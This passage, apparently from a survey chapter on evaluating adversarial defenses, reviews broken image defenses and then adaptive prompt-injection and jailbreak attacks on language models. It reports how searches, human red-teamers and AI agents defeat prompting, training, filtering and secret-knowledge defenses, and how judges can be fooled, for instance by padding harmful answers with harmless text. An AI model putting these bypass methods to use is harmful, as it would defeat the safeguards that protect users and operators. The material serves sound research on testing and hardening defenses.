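- They tried no attack designed for Sabre, no attack without gradients, no label-only attack and no random noise.
- They ran several nearly identical attacks instead of a varied set.
- They did not test the defense with its components removed.
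- They gave the accuracy of adversarial training on handwritten digits as 30% at a budget of 0.3, when the correct figure is over 90%.

The Sabre paper also compares Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defense, but doesn't mention that other researchers had broken ME-Net or try the attack they used.

The cause was a misuse of BPDA. Sabre's filter was differentiable, so an attacker could compute its true gradient, but the evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a much less useful approximation. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 brought it to 0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy also fell to 0%.

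The developers replied that Sabre removes noise, including noise already present in unmodified samples, and that this explains the higher accuracy under attack. They accepted the gray-image argument in theory but said it did not guarantee that any particular attack would find such an image. That is true, but it means the 92.66% resulted from the attack's failure. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model, to which Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them. In response to the point about removing components, the developers cited an appendix that tested Sabre with and without its "non-core" parts.

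They then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with another small change:

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA hid a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Another rounding step made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
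| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

Carlini's result for the second version is for a CIFAR-10 model he trained with the developers' code, because they had not yet released a trained one. The developers first said that the original defense included rounding, but later released the fourth version without rounding, which they said was the code behind the original experiments. That version did not reproduce the published result either: its accuracy under PGD was 100%, compared with 93% in the paper. Carlini sent the developers the adversarial examples that had reduced accuracy to 4%, but they declined to check them.

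## Testing defenses of language models

An evaluator testing an image classifier can start with PGD, which takes little compute and usually works unless something blocks the gradient. No attack on language models is as dependable. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that adaptive testing of language model defenses was worse than adaptive testing of image defenses had been ten years earlier. They broke twelve defenses, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

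### Why image methods transfer badly to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but has to swap a whole token to change text. The gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of a swap, because a single different word can change the model's response unpredictably.

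The standard gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then tests them on the model. The original version takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize 20 tokens. By comparison, PGD on images usually converges within 1,000 steps.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, a language model writes attacks in ordinary language and revises them after seeing the target's responses. Both attacks targeted Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with no added defense, on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. TAP succeeded in up to 45.2% of trials and GCG in up to 24.1%, even though only GCG used the model's weights. Optimizing one injection to work across many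 tasks took 21.9 hours with GCG and 2.4 hours with TAP.

Hofer and colleagues also replaced the tokens chosen using the gradient with random ones on two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random tokens and about 25% with the gradient, so the gradient did not measurably help the attacker. When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on an image classifier, evaluators suspect gradient masking. Here it happened on a model with no defense that could mask gradients, so the same result is much weaker evidence of masking in a language model. These experiments used small models and limited computation, and *Claudini* showed that AI agents can now improve attack algorithms, so gradient attacks may get better.

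Evaluators also have no perturbation budget to limit the search or to plot accuracy against, and the lack of a limit suits human attackers. Simple algorithms find adversarial images far better than people do, but in 2025 people were still regularly beating algorithms at attacking language models, through creative trial and error. Nasr and colleagues compare this to ordinary computer security, where experts find most of the best attacks and use software as an aid.

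### Fixed attack lists and generic attacks

Because good automated attacks are scarce, developers usually test a defense in one of two ways, and Nasr and colleagues consider both inadequate. Many use a static attack set, which is a fixed list of already published attacks. Others run a generic automated attack such as GCG or TAP on a small budget, without adapting it to the defense.

Published attacks worked on the models available at the time, but newer models often resist them even without a defense, so a low success rate may not be due to the defense being tested. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, even with no defense, while Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 75% of the time. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) set aside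 two well-known lists of harmful requests because undefended models already refused almost everything on them. Attack success was 0.7% on one list and 2.2% on the other.

A generic attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. TAP depends heavily on the language model that writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to search for one injection that worked across many tasks, the attack succeeded against Qwen3-4B 10.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when they used GPT-5. The attacking model's safety training can also weaken the attack. Before Hofer and colleagues changed its instructions, GPT-5-mini refused so often that 37% of the injections were empty. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate could have mistaken these refusals for robustness.

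### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues describe an attack on a language model as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the most promising ones, and uses the results to update how it proposes the next batch. Since the scores come from the defended system, the search adapts to that defense. They used four kinds of attacker:

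- Gradient methods use the model's gradients to choose tokens. Nasr and colleagues tried GCG on only one defense and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for higher scores. The model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example.
- Search methods use a language model to vary earlier candidates and keep a diverse set of good ones. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
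- Human red-teamers competed online for \$20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand, since an automated attack may exploit flaws in the scoring instead of breaking the defense.

| Group | Defense | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
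| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known attacks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
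| Filtering | Protect AI | Screens text with a classifier | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Screens text with Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

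The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON come from agents running on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

The prompting defenses did not visibly change which kinds of attack worked. A carefully written prompt could block a fixed list of attacks, but the attackers found other wordings that worked.

Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of all three training defenses to training on attacks collected or generated beforehand, a mistake researchers had already made with image classifiers. The models learned to resist those attacks and little else. Adversarial training worked for image classifiers when Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks against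 the current model throughout training.

A filter has to recognize an injection from its wording, but many successful injections looked like routine office messages. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block legitimate text. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four filters, but it reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

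The last two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The attacker therefore needs text that lets the separate model repeat the key but still diverts the main model from its task. Nasr and colleagues achieved both every time, and the diverted model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

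MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted text. The search reached a 76% attack success rate without any information about MELON, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. An attacker who had read the paper and the code reached 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by at most 19 percentage points, and under Kerckhoffs' principle the developers should not count that reduction as robustness.

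### What the results depend on

Most of the rates in the table above are for one underlying model. Nasr and colleagues also tested seven of the defenses on other models, and the results for GPT-5 Mini look quite different. The percentages below are attack success rates on AgentDojo.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
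|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A developer could have paired any of these defenses with GPT-5 Mini and truthfully reported that the fixed attack never succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack alone was enough to show that several of the defenses were weak. The gap between fixed and adaptive results therefore depends heavily on the model.

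Some defenses did help GPT-5 Mini against the search. Spotlighting, which was nearly useless on Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that more computation, such as several searches per scenario, would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too. That is plausible, but they did not test it, so the evidence that these defenses fail completely is weaker for GPT-5 Mini than for the other models.

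Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their figures to rank defenses. The 98% for RPO measures answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection used to test jailbreaks, while the 71% for PIGuard measures actions by a software agent. Even the seven defenses in the second table are hard to rank, because the researchers ran one search per scenario and report that results vary a lot from run to run. They also left some attacker goals out of the Protect AI test because the filter hid the information the attacker was after.

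### People against one automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the competition with their automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. They conclude that evaluators cannot yet rely on automated attacks alone.

The comparison was uneven because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries. A large group can succeed even if each member is unlikely to succeed alone, just as one attacker can succeed by making many attempts that are each unlikely to work.

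It is fairer to compare the search with individuals. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison is still rough, because participants divided their time unevenly. The results are a good reason to include people in an evaluation, because the participants together found attacks that the search missed. But the results don't show that a skilled person is much better than a search, or how the search would have done with several hundred runs.

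Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of the competition's submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the attack easier. The participants who tried the defended version may have been more skilled or already have learned what worked on the undefended one.

### Defenses that restrict what an agent can do

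Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was certain to fail. They add that these defenses suit only a limited range of tasks. Their headline result, that they broke twelve defenses, therefore excludes the kind most likely to survive.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four defenses that restrict an agent's actions and six that use prompting or filtering. The attacker learns only how often an injection succeeded. A language model uses the results so far to infer what kind of defense is present and writes a new version of the injection, up to six times per target. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, this search raised the success rate against two filters, from 0% under the fixed attack to 28.0% for PIGuard and from 12.6% to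 33.4% for DataFilter.

The 28.0% attack success rate against PIGuard is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The two studies used different underlying models, but Nasr and colleagues also allowed the attacker up to 800 queries and gave it the filter's confidence score. An adaptive attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many queries the attacker could make and what feedback it received.

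The restrictive defenses did better. DRIFT, which limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request, let through 2.6% of the fixed attacks and 6.4% of the adaptive ones on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from and stop untrusted text from controlling sensitive actions. Rewording an injection doesn't get around these restrictions if the developers specified them correctly. *AutoDojo* shares four of its six authors with ROPE, so an outside test of ROPE would be useful.

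This protection often makes the agent less useful. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. ROPE and Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call, reduced task completion by at most 7 points.

An attack's success also depends on how much of the task the user leaves open. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, such as a change to a given address, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever an outside document listed. In the second case, an injected task can look like part of the data the user asked for. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests will overstate how well a filter protects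 people who delegate more.

*AutoDojo* sometimes reports a lower success rate for the adaptive attack than for the fixed one, because Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the ones the search started with. A real attacker could reuse a starting injection that works. To estimate the worst case, an evaluator should count a scenario as broken if either attack succeeds.

### Have developers adopted adaptive tests?

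In June 2026, Ma and colleagues wrote that developers still tested most prompt-injection defenses on fixed, handwritten attacks. Progent's developers were among the exceptions. They attacked the part of their defense that uses a language model to update its rules, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. LaunchSafe Research reproduced and extended this test on an open-weight model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). In *AutoDojo*, the success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini was 7.7%, somewhat above the developers' range but still low. Independent tests like these are the best evidence that a defense resists attacks.

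Bayoumi and colleagues tested their own jailbreak defense in both ways. The defense wraps the user's message in markers, adds a safety reminder, and has the model review its answer before releasing it. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B for 300 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Defense | Fixed prompts, one attempt | Adaptive attacker, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
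| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The layered defense did best in both tests, but the fixed prompts made it look much safer than it was. On Llama-3.1-8B, the other model tested, testing with fixed prompts even ranked two defenses in the wrong order.

Most of the increase came from having more attempts rather than from what the attacker learned between them. An attacker who never saw the model's replies still defeated the layered defense on 41 of 100 sampled requests. Allowing retries can therefore expose much of the weakness that a single-attempt benchmark misses. The 45.0% is probably still too low for a determined attacker, since the attacks came from a small open model running on a consumer graphics card.

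These examples do not show how common adaptive tests have become. Even if every language model defense were tested adaptively, readers would still have to check how strong the attacker was, as they did with the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

### Tests by laboratories and government institutes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition to attack AI agents. The competition involved AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and staff from both bodies helped write the paper. On the security company Gray Swan's platform, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in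 its final reply.

Participants broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate does not show that a model is nearly safe, because the number of successful attacks on each model kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts. The attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas when the competition ended, so a longer one would probably have produced more successful attacks on every model.

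Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. The results are not a strict upper bound, though, since better attackers could have succeeded more often with the same information. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the attack success rates may not match those of the products people use.

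OpenAI later used the same competition's scenarios to test an automated attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write prompt injections while training other models to resist it. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 more often than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt per scenario and did better when it could test its attacks on the target.

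This weakens the claim that people are the best attackers, at least for writing an injection when the scenario and goal are fixed. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model, and none of the old human attacks worked. Neither result is strong evidence of robustness, because the human attacks are now a fixed list and GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from the same attacker that tested it. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net had also looked robust against the attacks used to train them. Wallace and colleagues held back some of the strongest attacks and whole types of task from training. In tests on these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, a more cautious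 guide to how it would do against a new attacker.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much the attacker's ability matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By late 2026, attacks that people had written for the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then set 16 AI agents to work together on each of 100 new scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attackers failed.

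| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

An evaluator using only the weaker attackers would have found no successful injection against Gemini 4 Argon, but when Argon attacked itself with the full budget, injections succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Robustness fell from 87% to 66% as the budget roughly doubled, which suggests that the search had not converged.

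The attackers' goals in this test were harmless, such as making an agent record made-up health readings while it booked a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows instructions it should ignore, separately from whether it recognizes a dangerous act. A model that failed this test might still refuse to send out someone's passwords. The researchers also switched off the defenses Google runs outside the model.

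A smaller test shows how much such choices matter. It used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's outside defenses on. A version of the same attack, with a different attacking model and only 25 queries, broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of them. The only public adaptive attack that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce broke it in two. The strongest attack had broken the same model in 99% of the harmless-goal scenarios. Neither the six in 80 nor the 99% by itself describes how secure the model is in use.

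### Defenses that stop only unskilled attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that poorly informed attackers are more common than well-informed ones, so a developer might still value a simple filter that stops only crude attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defense, because they are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but object to presenting such a filter as robust.

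The value of a filter such as PIGuard depends on how much protection it adds to the model behind it. AgentDojo's fixed attack failed every time against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so PIGuard could not improve on that result, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%. A filter may be more useful in front of an older or weaker model on which crude attacks still succeed.

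Unskilled attackers can also reuse strategies that other people discovered, or have a language model rewrite their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The attacker in *AutoDojo* needed only six rewrites from a commercial language model, and anyone can pay for access to one. A developer who claims protection only against unskilled attackers should therefore test the defense against an attacker with such a model and a few attempts, instead of against a list of old attacks.

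## Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded

An evaluator has to decide which of a language model's answers count as a successful attack. Unlike an image classifier's predictions, these answers can't be checked against a correct label. The model may begin with a refusal and then help, agree to help but say nothing useful, or answer a different question. How the evaluator counts such answers can change the attack success rate more than the choice of attack does.

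### Ways of scoring an answer

Researchers usually treat human labels as the reference, but people are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. Evaluations that produce thousands of answers therefore rely on a judge, a program that decides whether an attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the main kinds of judge.

Early jailbreak studies used refusal matching, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a fixed list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it only checks whether those phrases are absent.

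Other judges are trained classifiers. The HarmBench classifier, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to read a harmful request and an answer, then output yes or no. Some researchers instead reuse moderation filters, which detect harmful content of any kind. These filters often measure the wrong thing, because an answer can be toxic without helping with the request, or give dangerous help in neutral language.

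A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written scoring instructions, which may ask for a single verdict or several separate ratings.

### Empty jailbreaks

A disguise that gets a request past a model's refusals can also spoil the answer. The result may be an empty jailbreak, in which the model complies but gives nothing useful. In 2024, Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a scoring method meant to exclude such answers. The judge first decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula as

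$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. A fluent answer with no specifics, rated 5 for convincingness and 1 for specificity, scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. One attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the answer back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% with refusal matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight attacks under refusal matching and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 model. When they read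 the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The trained classifier was sometimes stricter than the Qwen3 judge. For an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the Qwen3 judge found a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual answers, so they could not tell which of the two was more accurate.

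Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, had five graduate students score the answers to attacks based on 200 AdvBench requests, with disagreements settled by majority vote. They counted an attack as a failure if the answer was a refusal, irrelevant, too vague to help, or factually wrong. The table shows success rates on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, for three attacks. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting the request. ReNeLLM rewords the request and places it inside another task, and CodeChameleon turns it into an encrypted programming exercise.

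| Scored by | PAIR | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Refusal matching | 72.5% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard | 48.5% | 83.5% | 15.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 47.0% | 65.0% | 12.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 32.5% | 41.5% | 3.5% |

CodeChameleon had the highest success rate of the three attacks under refusal matching and the lowest when people judged the answers. Weaker models struggled with the decryption and often gave irrelevant answers. ReNeLLM sometimes changed the meaning of the request while rewording it, for instance from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft. A judge that checks only for harmful content may still count an answer to the changed request as a success.

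Liu and colleagues also built a judge that compares each answer with a prepared outline of what a full answer would contain. Its total came within 3.5 points of the human total for all three attacks. But a judge can match the human total while getting individual answers wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

### How false positives add up

A false positive here is a harmless answer that the judge marks as a successful attack. Many attacks try again and again until the judge reports a success, which gives the judge many chances to make this mistake. Suppose that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers and that its errors are independent. After $K$ attempts that all fail, the probability of at least one reported success is

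$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attack counts as successful if any of 100 attempts is labeled harmful. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false success is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The evaluator would report a 63% attack success rate against a model that had never given a harmful answer. With a perfect judge, the evaluator would report the same rate for a model that gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts, so the rate alone is not enough to tell the two models apart.

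Common judges wrongly flag safe answers far more than 1% of the time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open judges on 100 answers with human labels, and each wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the safe ones. At 12%, the rate for two of the four, five failed attempts would produce at least one false success 47% of the time.

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, because it tends to repeat a mistake on similar answers. If all its errors fell on a tenth of the requests, it could wrongly report success on at most that tenth, however many attempts the attacker made. The formula therefore shows how serious the problem can become but cannot be used to correct for it.

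Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 for each of their 50 requests, without disguising the requests. Refusal matching counted every request as a success, while the Qwen3 judge counted half. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and refusal matching would count these as successes. Repeated attempts can also produce real failures of the model, so the judge's lower figure may be correct.

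### Correcting for precision

A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are harmful. The simplest correction multiplies the reported rate by the precision:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\text{precision}.$$

If an evaluator reports an 80% success rate and the judge's precision is 0.4, the corrected rate is 32%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses this correction to compare several attacks. One of them, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In the paper's highlighted example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

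Multiplying by precision makes sense when each reported success rests on one flagged answer. If the evaluator collects $N$ flagged answers for the same goal, and each is independently genuine with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is genuine is $1-(1-p)^N$. At a precision of 0.4, this is 40% for one flagged answer and 92% for five. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge misunderstands the topic, since all five answers may then be false positives for the same reason.

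Precision also leaves out the harmful answers that the judge failed to flag. Multiplying the reported rate by precision can only lower it, but the true rate may be higher than reported if the judge misses many successes.

### Judges at near-chance accuracy

*A Coin Flip for Safety* attacked four open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The attacks were PAIR, Best-of-N, GCG, a judge-guided version of GCG, and repeated sampling of the unchanged request. People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The paper compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

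The judges' accuracy averaged below 60% on a sample of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unchanged requests, and as high as 58% on the larger Gemma model's.

A judge can do badly because its threshold for calling an answer harmful is too high or too low. The researchers tested this by calculating how often JailJudge gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one. This measure does not depend on the threshold, and guessing would give 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the result was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

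The March 2026 text of the paper gives the number of human-labeled answers as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 in others. The second figure is probably right, because the researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272. The text also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper also reports that higher ratings were rarer, which suggests that only about 22% of the answers were harmful.

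How the researchers chose answers to label matters more. They labeled only those that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged, since labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. This removed most of the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 900 clear refusals and 100 flagged answers, and another judge gets all the refusals right but only 54 of the flagged answers. Its accuracy is 54% on the flagged answers and 95.4% overall. Judges could therefore score near chance in this study and still have the high agreement that their developers reported.

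The result still matters because the flagged answers determine the attack success rate. But it does not show how judges perform on a typical sample of answers, and it cannot reveal successes that StrongREJECT missed.

The human labels also measured whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its answer was useful, so malicious code that would not run could count as harmful. A judge that requires usable help would disagree with some of these labels because its definition of success is stricter. Under that definition, even fewer of the flagged answers would have counted as successes.

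### Why a panel of judges may not help

If judges made unrelated mistakes, an evaluator could reduce the errors by taking a majority vote. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this idea with a measure of agreement. If a share $p$ of the judges calls an answer harmful, the agreement score is

$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. With four judges, $S$ is 1 when they are unanimous, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly.

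For several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. When three of the judges misclassified an answer, the fourth usually did too, with accuracy as low as 17% on these answers. If the judges' errors were unrelated, the fourth would have been wrong no more often on these answers than on others. The judges may rely on similar cues, such as malicious-sounding language. Agreement among judges can therefore mean that they share a weakness.

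The researchers also released the 41 requests on which the judges did best, where average accuracy rose to 70%. Using only these requests makes comparisons more reliable, but a judge that is wrong on 30% of answers is still poor. A benchmark of easily judged requests may also leave out harms that are hard to recognize, such as propaganda.

### Successes that judges miss

Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. Eiras and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers in different styles without changing whether they were harmful, and a human annotator's labels for the new versions matched the original ones almost perfectly. When the answers read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard, another open judge, missed 12%, up from 2%. The test set had only 50 harmful answers, so the 24-point increase for the HarmBench classifier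 represents 12 answers.

They also added harmless text before and after each answer, leaving the harmful part in place. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges, but it now missed every harmful answer. The HarmBench classifier missed no more than before, but a long enough harmless passage at the end raised its miss rate to 94%. A model that surrounds dangerous help with harmless text could therefore get a very low attack success rate from such a judge.

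Small general-purpose models can fail as judges even when no one is trying to fool them. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, used eight judges to sort 900 answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. A judge based on Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of the answers as compliance, whereas a reference judge labeled 128 that way. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the answers, but a judge that labeled every answer a refusal would have agreed with the reference judge on 71.6%.

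The small judges labeled most of the compliant answers as evasion. Their instructions described evasion partly as turning to fiction or educational overviews, and many of the attacks had deliberately presented harmful answers as one or the other. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers a judge puts in each category. Checking these counts requires no human labels, and a result of 180 evasions and no compliance is a reason to read some of the evasions.

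The reference judge may have missed successes too. Human annotators labeled a sample of the answers, and Bin Safi estimated from their labels that 28.2% were compliant. The reference judge's labels for the same sample gave 14.9%.

### Errors that change comparisons

A judge that overestimated every attack's success rate by the same amount would still rank the attacks correctly. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested whether two popular judges differed by a constant amount. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored the resulting 5,269,564 answers with both the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT model. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition, but the gap varied widely, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. The choice of judge could therefore change which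 model looked safer.

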